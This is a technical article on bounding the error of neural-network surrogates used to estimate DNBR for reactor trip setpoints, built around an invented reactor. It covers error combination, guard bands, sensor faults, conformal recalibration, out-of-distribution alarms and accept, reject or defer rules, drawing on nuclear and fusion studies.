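1. List the sources of error in the whole instrument channel.
2. For each random, independent error, find an interval that contains it with 95% probability at 95% confidence. Where data are too scarce, they document a bounding value and use it instead.
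3. Combine these intervals as the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Add the other errors, such as known biases and errors that depend on one another, usually by direct addition.
5. Move the setpoint away from the analytical limit by the total, which the standard calls the total loop uncertainty.

For a quantity that is dangerous when high, the setpoint is the analytical limit minus the total loop uncertainty, a result quoted by a commenter in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). DNBR is dangerous when low, so the uncertainty is added instead. If the invented reactor's analytical limit were 1.30, its setpoint would be 1.384 if the errors were treated as independent and 1.414 if they were summed directly. A displayed DNBR of 1.40 would trip the reactor only in the second case. A real analytical limit would also have to allow for the DNBR lost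 while the control rods fall.

An instrument's estimated drift depends on how the errors are combined. Suppose a manufacturer quotes a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range per six months, and the plant calibrates every 24 months. Adding the four periods gives 1.0%, while combining them as independent errors gives 0.5%. The NRC describes a long discussion with industry about which is right. According to a footnote in the standard, the cautious choice depends on how the estimate is used. The larger estimate is cautious for the setpoint, but the smaller one is cautious for the tolerance that technicians apply when they test an instrument, because a generous tolerance could hide a failing instrument. Similarly, a neural network's developer needs a generous error allowance in the bound and a tight one when checking whether the network still works.

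Regulatory Guide 1.105 does not treat neural networks separately. But when commenters asked about errors from digital electronics, NRC staff replied that a setpoint has to account for all uncertainties in the channel, including digital ones. If the channel includes a DNBR network, the setpoint would therefore have to account for the network's surrogate error at the 95/95 level, which takes a slightly larger allowance than plain conformal prediction gives.

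### Fixed in advance or recalculated at each reading

Suppose sensor error gives the hypothetical reactor's DNBR a standard deviation of 0.025 in some conditions, 0.045 in others and 0.070 in the worst. A fixed allowance has to be large enough for the worst conditions.

| Standard deviation of DNBR | Fixed allowance | Recalculated allowance | Power recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.041 | 3.0% |
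| 0.045 | 0.115 | 0.074 | 1.6% |
| 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.115 | None |

The fixed allowance is easier to review, since a regulator can check one number and the few worst cases behind it. Technicians can also test a setpoint that doesn't change. The recalculated allowance comes from the same network as the DNBR estimate, so a network with the wrong slope gets both wrong. In the earlier example with two competing places along the fuel, a linearised bound was too high by 0.056.

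Besides recovering power, a recalculated allowance grows if the plant enters a condition more sensitive than any the engineers considered, whereas a fixed allowance stays the same. A sensible compromise is to recalculate the allowance but never let it fall below an approved minimum. With a minimum of 0.074, the invented reactor would recover 1.6% of power in the two less sensitive conditions, and the allowance would remain even if a slope were wrongly close to zero.

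### How cautious steps pile up

The limit of 1.30 already includes a 95% allowance for the scatter of the heat flux formula. The bound then adds separate allowances for sensor error and surrogate error. Since the three errors are unlikely to be at their worst together, the combined bound is more cautious than 95%.

The earlier assumptions allow a calculation of how much more. The formula's scatter has a standard deviation of 0.18, the sensor error 0.045 and the surrogate error 0.024. If they are independent and normal, each rule requires a certain display before the reactor may run, and a rod at exactly that display has the following risk of DNB:

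| Rule | Display needed | Risk of DNB |
|---|---|---|
| One 95% bound on all three errors combined | 1.312 | 5% |
| Limit of 1.30, plus sensor and surrogate error combined | 1.384 | 2.1% |
| Limit, plus two 95% allowances | 1.414 | 1.4% |
| Limit, plus two 97.5% allowances | 1.436 | 1.1% |
| Limit, plus the worst corner of the sensor errors and a 95% surrogate allowance | 1.53 | 0.3% |

When an analyst combines all three errors, the formula's scatter is so large that the other two add only 0.012 to the required display value. Treating them separately adds 0.084 or more. The top row and the row with two 97.5% allowances differ by 0.124, or 5% of power.

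There is a good argument for keeping some of this hidden caution. A constant error in the formula affects every reactor that uses it, but a combined calculation treats that error like sensor noise that will average out. The hidden caution may also cover mistakes that nobody listed. However, no one chose its size, which depends on how many steps the analysis happens to have. An engineer who splits one error into two separately bounded parts adds caution without learning anything new.

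### What a needless shutdown costs

A two-day shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $2.4 million of electricity at the assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Running 4.6% below full power for six weeks loses about as much.

Needless shutdowns can also reduce safety. The consultancy Adelard discusses a trip function based on machine learning in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard warns that frequent false alarms may increase risk by putting stress on operators and other plant systems, and that they undermine confidence in the system. It doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

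In the guard-band table, widening the band from 0.045 to 0.074 prevented about four unsafe acceptances and caused about 740 extra rejections. If every rejection meant a shutdown, the wider band would reduce total risk only if running in one unsafe state were more than about 185 times as likely to cause damage as one needless shutdown. That condition may not hold, because the 1.30 limit is already so cautious that a state slightly below it is not very dangerous.

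### Surrogates built to err on the safe side

Some developers build the caution into the surrogate itself. An ordinary surrogate is fitted to have an average error of zero, so about half of its predictions are too optimistic. In *Safety Margins for Conservative Surrogates*, Viana, Picheny and Haftka (2009) let the user choose what share of the predictions should be safe, then shift all predictions by the margin that achieves it. They find the margin by *cross-validation*, which means leaving out some of the training points, refitting the surrogate and measuring its errors on the points left out. Their *Designing conservative surrogates with cross validation* (2010) develops the approach further for structures, where underestimating the highest stress could lead to failure.

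The shift makes the surrogate less accurate. If a surrogate's errors are normal with a standard deviation s, making 95% of its predictions safe takes a shift of 1.645s and raises the root-mean-square error to s√(1 + 1.645²), about 1.9s. Making 99% safe raises it to 2.5s. The shift and the loss of accuracy are both proportional to s, so Viana and colleagues fit several types of surrogate to limit the loss. If the surrogate is already conservative, subtracting the surrogate allowance again counts the same error twice.

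*Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing, tests how far caution and accuracy conflict in a safety classification. Airliners pump nitrogen-enriched air into their fuel tanks to keep oxygen too low for an explosion. To certify such a system, engineers simulate more than 10,000 flights and calculate how much of the time the tanks are flammable. The researchers trained networks on three quarters of 12,000 simulated flights and tested them on the rest. The networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for each minute. A minute is flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range and at least one oxygen level is above its limit.

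| Model | Flammable minutes found | Flammable predictions that were right | All minutes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network with 109 outputs | 93.7% | 94.0% | 99.918% |
| Network with the 19 relevant outputs | 98.4% | 95.9% | 99.961% |
| Ensemble of such networks | 98.6% | 97.5% | 99.973% |

The last column is nearly useless for judging safety. The other figures imply that only about 0.7% of the minutes were flammable, so a model that never predicted danger would still score about 99.3%.

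Heidari and colleagues describe a guard band on each prediction, which widens the dangerous temperature range and lowers the oxygen limit so that the network misses fewer flammable minutes but raises more false alarms. They give no results for it, but their figures show that the right size for the guard band depends on the safety statement. Certification concerns the total time at risk, in which misses and false alarms offset each other. The ensemble overstates the number of flammable minutes by about 1%, and the single network with 19 outputs by about 2.7%. The earlier network is the worst classifier but understates the total by only 0.3%, an error on the unsafe side. A certifying engineer could accept the ensemble's small excess without a guard band, but a system that had to act in every flammable minute would still miss 1.4% of them with the ensemble.

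### Getting margin back

Lowering the required probability from 95% to 90% would recover power, but only by accepting more risk. The better options reduce an error or show that an allowance is larger than necessary. Starting from the bound of 1.286, which adds the two 95% allowances, they give:

| Change | New bound | Power recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the surrogate error | 1.306 | 0.8% |
| Halve the flow meter's error | 1.2996 | 0.5% |
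| Both | 1.320 | 1.3% |
| Show that the two errors are independent | 1.316 | 1.2% |

More training data near the limit should come first, because it takes only computing time and helps in the sensitive conditions where the plant has the least margin. The results of Papadopoulos and of Gaymann and colleagues showed that the new runs have to be close to the limit.

The next option is to set a separate allowance for each operating region. This needs no new hardware, and according to the table of fixed and recalculated allowances, it would recover up to 3% of power in the least sensitive region but nothing in the worst. *Conservative Surrogate Model Using Weighted Kriging Variance* supports this approach for surrogate error. It uses Kriging, a type of surrogate that estimates its own error at each point, and its adaptive margin performed better than a constant one because it grew where training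 samples were sparse. However, the system has to identify the plant's region from the same uncertain readings, so near a boundary it should use the larger of the two allowances.

A better flow meter ranks third on cost, because the plant has to buy, install and maintain it for a gain of about half a percent of power. It is still the most robust choice, since it reduces uncertainty about the real plant whichever network the plant uses. In the guard-band example, it would cut needless rejections at the 95% level from about 1,500 to 950 per 10,000 readings without letting more unsafe states through.

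Proving that the errors are independent removes an allowance without making any error smaller. It should therefore come last, after a developer has measured the correlation in each region, even though it seems to take little work for the margin it recovers.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements from regulators are mostly about machine learning in general. The Canadian, British and American regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in a paper that they say is neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The NRC also checked its own regulations and more than 500 guides. On a page last reviewed in November 2026, it calls the framework "generally sufficient" but says some areas may need more guidance. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 71 guides had potential gaps, and that the reviewers considered existing guidance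 insufficient for evaluating computations that use AI, which include surrogates for safety codes.

An NRC official thought the regulations were flexible enough but expected it to be harder to verify that a system is explainable, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). According to slides filed with the NRC, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether a submission is complete.

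In an international exercise, regulators, operators and developers worked through a hypothetical AI monitoring system. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that independent layers of protection remain essential. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that they discussed using AI to justify running closer to operating limits, which is what recovering DNBR margin means. They wanted diverse, redundant barriers, such as a physics model or fixed rules that check the AI's output.

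Britain is introducing AI in stages. ONR (2026) reported on trials of two applications that analyse images or video. Adelard's route map forecasts that regulators will accept AI first in low-integrity uses, within one to five years, and in critical systems within three to ten. Its example of an acceptable risk is a machine-learning trip function backed up by a conventional system or an operator.

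That condition could cancel the network's benefit. If the backup is the old simplified formula with its old allowance, it will trip the reactor first, and the plant will have to stay as far from the limit as before. If the backup has a smaller allowance, the plant keeps some of the recovered power but has less protection when the network is wrong. Anyone proposing a DNBR network would therefore have to choose the two setpoints together and count only the margin that remains with both in place.

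## When does the bound stop holding?

Every bound on the invented reactor's DNBR assumes that the sensors err as their error model describes and that the network errs about as much in the present state as it did in the calibration states. A faulty flow meter breaks the first assumption, and a core state unlike any in the training data breaks the second. In both cases the processor still displays a DNBR and a bound, and both may look normal.

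### One fault in a hundred

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the flow meter reads five standard errors too high, on top of its ordinary error. The true flow is then about 7.5% below the reading. DNBR falls by 0.030 for each standard error of flow, so with the fault the possible DNBR values centre on 1.25 instead of 1.40. The probability that DNBR is below a value y becomes

P(DNBR < y) = 0.99 Φ((y − 1.40)/0.045) + 0.01 Φ((y − 1.25)/0.045)

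where Φ is again the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. At y = 1.30, the healthy sensor contributes 1.3% and the faulty one contributes 1% × 87%, or about 0.9%. The exceedance probability therefore rises from 1.3% to about 2.2%, while the 95% bound only moves from 1.326 to about 1.322.

Under a normal error model, a reading at least five standard errors too high has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such extremes are much more likely than in a normal one. Occasional faults are one cause, but the whole distribution can also have this shape. The last column of the table assumes that DNBR follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, scaled to the same standard deviation of 0.045.

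| Statement | Normal errors | 1% chance of the flow fault | Heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 95% bound | 1.326 | 1.322 | 1.339 |
| 99% bound | 1.295 | 1.276 | 1.282 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1.307 | 1.292 | 1.299 |

The 95% bound is higher with the heavy-tailed curve than with the normal one because, for the same standard deviation, a heavy-tailed curve has more probability near its centre as well as in its tails. An engineer who looked only at that bound would conclude that heavy tails make the reactor safer. The average of the worst 5% falls below 1.30 with both curves.

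The 2.2% is an average over plants with and without the fault. In a plant that has it, DNBR has an 87% chance of being below 1.30, and the bound of 1.322 holds only about 5% of the time. The 1% fault probability is also hard to establish. At that rate, 100 calibration records have a 37% chance of containing no fault, and it takes 299 records without one to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%.

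Comparing redundant meters is more effective than refining the error model. If a plant has four flow meters with independent errors and one is offset by five standard errors, its difference from the average of the other three is 4.3 times the normal scatter of that difference. An offset of two standard errors produces a difference of only 1.7 times the normal scatter and would probably go unnoticed, but it shifts the average of all four meters by half a standard error, which changes DNBR by 0.015.

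### When many sensors fail at once

The comparison works badly if most of the sensors are wrong. Zhu, Lee and colleagues (2000) describe such a case at a South Korean plant in *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation Uncertainty of Wolsong Units*. Units 2, 3 and 4 each have twelve transmitters that report the amount of water in the steam generators to the second of two shutdown systems. The plant's rules called for calibration every three or four years. In August 1999, after about two years of operation, an inspector found that eight of the twelve transmitters in Unit 2, eight in Unit 3 and five or six in Unit 4 had drifted beyond their allowed values. Some were outside the values the safety analysis assumed. Unit 4's were already out of range at the first weekly check, a few months after operation began.

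The problem had appeared earlier, during an outage in December 1998, when nine of Unit 2's twelve transmitters were out of range. Neither the plant's staff nor the regulator fully understood it, because calibration data were hard to get. As a temporary remedy, the staff began comparing the transmitters weekly with those of the first shutdown system, which used different equipment, and had a week to recalibrate any that were out of range.

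A more accurate sensor can also turn out to be less accurate than expected. U.S. plants calculate reactor power partly from the flow of feedwater, the water they pump into the reactor or its steam generators. According to an NRC press release (2007), some plants relied on new ultrasonic flow meters when they asked to run at slightly higher power. As with the invented reactor, a smaller measurement error would allow more power.

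According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003), engineers at the Byron plant in Illinois found that readings from the ultrasonic meters on four feedwater lines disagreed with a measurement on the pipe that joins them. Byron Unit 1 might have exceeded its licensed power by about 1.5% and Unit 2 by 0.6%. The nearby Braidwood plant then found a possible excess of up to 0.8% in one of its units. Operators reduced power and went back to using their older venturi meters without the ultrasonic corrections on the suspect lines.

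The NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, a 2007 staff note, attributes overpower at six plants to this type of meter and calls the problem economically significant but of "limited safety concern". The NRC (2007) suspended its approval of the meter's supporting report that September, four years after the events at Byron. For the invented reactor, an unnoticed power error of 1.5% would lower DNBR by 0.0375, more than the 0.026 of margin left at the 95% bound.

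### What missing data does to a trained model

Sensors also stop sending data, sometimes during the event they are supposed to detect. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, tested this for nuclear fusion with records from MAST, a British tokamak that ran from 1999 to 2013. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. In a disruption, the confinement collapses within milliseconds and the stored energy hits the walls. Gupta trained four models to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead from the previous 150 milliseconds of 18 signals.

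Gupta trained the models on undamaged data from 200 plasma pulses, then tested them on 50 other pulses after corrupting the signals in six ways: deleting values at random, deleting whole channels, removing one category of instrument at a time, cutting gaps in time, removing groups of instruments that fail together, and cutting off the end of the record. Zeros replaced the missing values. An alarm sounded if the predicted current fell below a set fraction of its average. Errors are relative to the scatter of the true current, so a model that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

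| Model | Error, full data | Half of all values missing | Last 20–60% of the record missing | Alarms before disruption, full data | Alarms, last quarter missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on summary statistics | 0.494 | +145% | +8% to +37% | 20 of 50 | Not given |
| Recurrent network | 0.496 | +57% | +212% | 26 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transformer | 0.470 | +85% | +143% to +205% | 24 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
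| Convolutional network | 0.528 | +201% | +68% to +168% | 30 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The transformer was the most accurate model on full data but lost most of its alarms when the end of the record was missing. The recurrent network raised no alarms in that case because it depends so heavily on the latest values.

Repeating the last valid reading removed almost all the damage that random gaps caused in the recurrent network and the transformer, but it helped much less when a long final stretch was missing. Filling that stretch with the training-data average brought the recurrent network's alarms back to 50 of 50. This is weak evidence that the fill works, because every test pulse ended in a disruption. Gupta therefore couldn't count false alarms, and an alarm that always sounds would also score 50 of 50. With half the record missing, filling with the average raised the network's prediction error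 from 1.55 to 1.88. Gupta also set the alarm thresholds on the test pulses and trained each model only once.

A sensor that stops reporting is dangerous for a DNBR bound if the processor treats the substitute value, a zero or an outdated value, as a reading. The sampling method would then draw ordinary sensor errors around that value and return a narrow bound around the wrong DNBR. The processor has to mark the reading as missing and sample that input over every value it could plausibly have in the plant. Sampling each missing input separately may not be enough, because instruments can fail together. In all 300 MAST pulses that Gupta examined, two instruments had identical shares of missing data because they shared a trigger.

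### A fusion surrogate in unfamiliar conditions

Cross-checks between sensors don't help if every sensor is right but the network has never seen a similar state. The fullest recent test of this problem is Vakhshouri's *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (November 2026). The surrogates predict how fast an instability grows at the edge of a tokamak's plasma, where the pressure falls steeply. A growth rate of zero means the edge is stable. The physics codes take minutes to hours for each plasma, while the surrogates take milliseconds. Vakhshouri works for dataquanta, which builds such surrogates and paid for the study, so the company had an interest in good results. But Vakhshouri wrote down the main hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results, and reported the hypotheses that failed.

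The main test used 38,879 simulated plasmas resembling those of JET, a large European tokamak. Their growth rates ranged from 0 to 0.59. Vakhshouri trained five networks, averaged them, and used conformal prediction to set an interval meant to cover 90% of the reference code's values. On plasmas like the training set, the interval was ±0.016 and covered 89.9% of them.

Vakhshouri then trained and calibrated the networks only on the 70% of plasmas with the least triangular cross-sections and tested them on the rest. Coverage fell to 85.3%, narrowly missing Vakhshouri's prediction that it would fall below 85%, and the average error rose from 0.0083 to 0.0106. The change in shape was fairly mild, and a new machine would differ in many more ways.

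Even without any change of shape, coverage was about 95% for stable and nearly stable plasmas but only 78% for strongly unstable ones (growth rates above 0.2). This gap is not visible in the average. Calibrating separately for each range of predicted growth rate raised the 78% to 88%. It also narrowed the interval near the stability boundary to ±0.007, so in this case the safer procedure was also more useful for the closest decisions.

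### Recalibrating on new conditions

One remedy for a new shape is to run the reference code on a few of the new plasmas and recompute the interval from the network's errors on them, without retraining. Vakhshouri repeated this with 200 random draws of new cases. The last column, calculated from the Beta distribution that governs conformal coverage, gives the coverage below which 5% of draws should fall.

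| New simulations | Average coverage | Half-width of the interval | Unluckiest 5% of draws, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 | Below 74% |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 | Below 80% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 | Below 85% |

Thirty simulations restored average coverage, but in the worst 5% of draws coverage reached only 82%. The theory predicts a shortfall of about this size with only 30 cases, so it isn't peculiar to plasmas. A developer has one draw and can't tell whether it is an unlucky one. Using the largest of the 30 errors as the half-width, instead of the 28th smallest, would give at least 90% coverage with about 96% confidence, but the interval would be wider. For a reactor changing to a new fuel design, the corresponding 95/95 allowance for surrogate error requires 59 new runs of the code.

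The calibration cases have to be a random sample of the new conditions. Developers often prefer to simulate the cases on which their networks disagree most, since those should improve the networks more, but such cases are not typical and would give the wrong interval. In a separate test, Vakhshouri therefore reserved 30 random cases for calibration and used the networks to choose the others for retraining. This method needed 107 simulations to close half the accuracy gap, only slightly fewer than the 119 needed with random choices.

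*Weighted* conformal prediction needs no new runs of the code. It gives more weight to old calibration cases that resemble the new ones. For a partial change of shape, it raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1%. When the new shapes lay entirely outside the old range, it returned infinitely wide intervals for 99.7% of cases. These intervals are correct, because the old cases gave no information about the new shapes, but they have no practical use.

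### Alarms for unfamiliar states

Recalibration requires somebody to notice that conditions have changed. Vakhshouri tested two automatic alarms. One is the spread of the five networks' answers, which tends to grow where training data were sparse. The other is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input x lies from the training data:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average training input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. With a single input, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, d is also large for unusual combinations, such as high power with low temperature, even when each value is normal on its own. Vakhshouri set each threshold using only familiar cases, so that about 1% of them would cause a false alarm.

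When the plasma shape changed, the intervals missed 14.7% of the cases. The spread alarm fired on 2% of the cases, and 92% of those were misses, but it flagged only about one miss in eight. The distance alarm fired on 22% of the cases. Sending every case flagged by either alarm to the physics code removed about 60% of the misses and left 92.5% coverage on the other cases. Vakhshouri had not planned this last analysis in advance.

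The alarms behaved differently on real machines. Another surrogate, trained on a physics code called BOUT++, predicted a growth rate of 0.11 for a JET plasma where the code gave 1.81. The spread alarm fired for this plasma and for those from two other machines absent from training, but not for three plasmas that the surrogate had trained on. The distance alarm fired for all six, because nearly all the training data came from one plasma shape. These results show that the spread alarm can work, but six cases are too few to show how often it does. The JET error came partly from unfamiliar physics and partly from the program preparing the input data differently in training and in use.

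Checking that each input lies within its training range would sometimes be insufficient. For a plasma from the American tokamak DIII-D, all the overall quantities, such as size and current, were within range, but the networks' predictions differed widely because the pressure was more concentrated in the centre than in typical training cases.

Neither alarm reliably detects a faulty sensor. If the invented reactor's flow meter reads 7.5% too high, the inputs look like those of an ordinary core with good cooling, and the five networks will agree on its DNBR. A plant therefore needs cross-checks between its sensors as well as alarms for unfamiliar inputs.

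The spread can also be low when a network is wrong. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate for a different instability, in which the whole plasma moves up or down. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing the SPARC tokamak, funded the work. The 90% intervals, based on the spread of five networks without recalibration, covered 89.2% of cases from an existing machine, 86.8% of simulated SPARC cases, and 81.4% of the most extreme SPARC cases. The intervals widened in unfamiliar conditions, but not enough to maintain 90% coverage.

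Kumar and colleagues also tested the surrogate as a warning of fast growth, above 100 per second. It missed 5.8% of the fast-growing SPARC cases. In 11% of those misses, or about one in 160 of all fast-growing cases, the spread was below 1.8 times its usual level, so the network was wrong without unusual disagreement. Kumar and colleagues therefore conclude that the surrogate can't be the only safety barrier. When a version was trained without any SPARC data, its spread alarm fired on 67% of a set of SPARC cases and missed the other third. Those cases were chosen to overlap with the old machine's operating range, which makes them harder to recognise as new.

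Surrogates that predict how a system changes over time allow another check. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares a single long prediction with two successive predictions of half the length, and treats a large difference as a sign of error. This check needs only one network, but it misses errors that both approaches share.

### A reactor version of the same alarm

Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, tested the spread alarm on simulated accidents in which a coolant pump slowed down in EBR-II, a sodium-cooled research reactor. Networks estimated the highest fuel temperature, which no sensor measures, from twelve measurable quantities. If the spread exceeded a threshold, the program labelled the state "uncovered". Wang and colleagues counted a state as truly covered if the temperature error was small, so the most dangerous mistake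 was to label a badly predicted state as covered.

With a simple network, the alarm worked well. They took both thresholds from the training data, and the program wrongly labelled about 2% of the badly predicted states as covered. A recurrent network with a more varied set of accidents was harder:

| Thresholds for an ensemble of ten recurrent networks | Bad predictions labelled covered | Good predictions labelled uncovered |
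|---|---|---|
| Both from the training data | 978 of 8,129 | 459 of 3,449 |
| Both tuned | 3 of 5,805 | 86 of 5,773 |

The tuning gave a false "covered" label three times the weight of a false "uncovered" one. It also raised the temperature error that counts as bad to 1.5 °C, so the totals differ between the rows. The tuned spread threshold was far above any spread in the training data, and Wang and colleagues advise caution with such a threshold.

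The tuned result is probably too good because Wang and colleagues tuned and scored the thresholds on the same 14 accidents. Tuning an alarm for unfamiliar states requires examples of such states. Vakhshouri's thresholds use only familiar cases, so only the false-alarm rate is known. Wang and colleagues' method measures both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, but only for the types of accident that were simulated. A reactor developer could combine the methods by setting the threshold on familiar states and then measuring the miss rate on several accident types withheld from training.

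A large spread may also have a physical cause. Cazzola and colleagues suggest that when the uncertainty in their critical heat flux models widens locally, the cause is often either a change in boiling regime, where the behaviour is more random, or unfamiliar data. The operator can't tell which from the alarm alone, but needs a larger allowance in either case.

### Accept, reject or defer

Once there is an interval and an alarm, a program needs a rule for acting on them. Vakhshouri's rule compares the predicted growth rate γ, with half-width q, to the largest acceptable value B:

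- *Accept* the operating point if γ + q is below B.
- *Reject* it if γ − q is above B.
- *Defer* to the reference code in all other cases.

The test covered 42 operating points that were within the range of the surrogate's training runs but not among them. The surrogate took about 2 seconds for all 42, compared with roughly 12 hours for the code. Vakhshouri repeated the scan for limits from 0.05 to 0.45, and all 289 of the rule's confident decisions were correct. Depending on the limit, the rule decided between 43% and 98% of the points without the code.

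The 289 decisions reuse the same 42 points with different limits, so they are weaker evidence than 289 independent decisions would be. With 42 independent points and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. For the JET plasma, which lies outside the familiar range, the surrogate predicted 0.11 with a half-width of about 0.054. The rule would have accepted that prediction for a limit of 0.25, although the code's value was 1.81. An alarm therefore has to override the rule and defer the case even when the interval does not include the limit.

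For the invented reactor, the sum of the two 95% allowances is 0.114, so a displayed DNBR of 1.40 gives an interval from 1.286 to 1.514. The interval contains 1.30, so the case is deferred. An operating plant can't wait for the reference code, so the processor needs an immediate fallback, such as reducing power or switching to the older formula with its own allowance.

Kumar and colleagues propose graded responses for SPARC, based on the spread relative to its usual level. Below 1.5 times that level, the controller uses the surrogate directly. Between 1.5 and 2.5 times, it adds monitoring. At 2.5 times or more, it takes a conservative action or relies on an independent monitor, and runs the slow code if time permits. They describe the thresholds as empirical and not certified. Some of the missed fast-growing cases could fall in the middle band, where the only response is closer monitoring.

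Deferring also uses up the time that the surrogate saves. If a program sends 22.7% of cases to the code, as in Vakhshouri's test, the whole calculation can be at most 4.4 times faster than the code alone. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, found no saving in a simulation of neutrinos passing through matter. The loop drifted out of the surrogate's training range, so a correctly working alarm kept returning the calculation to the solver, and the combined program ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times the solver's speed. A DNBR network doesn't take its own outputs as inputs, but its alarm could fire just as persistently during an unfamiliar accident, and the plant would in effect be relying on the fallback.

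The fallback therefore has to be accurate in the states that trigger the alarm. For SPARC, the only physics model fast enough treats the plasma as a rigid body. Its average error was 31.7 per second, compared with 5.4 for the surrogate, and it underestimated growth most consistently in the most unstable plasmas. Kumar and colleagues would use it only for comparison. A reactor's older DNBR formula could have a similar weakness, so engineers should test it against the reference code in the flagged states and base its allowance on the errors they find.
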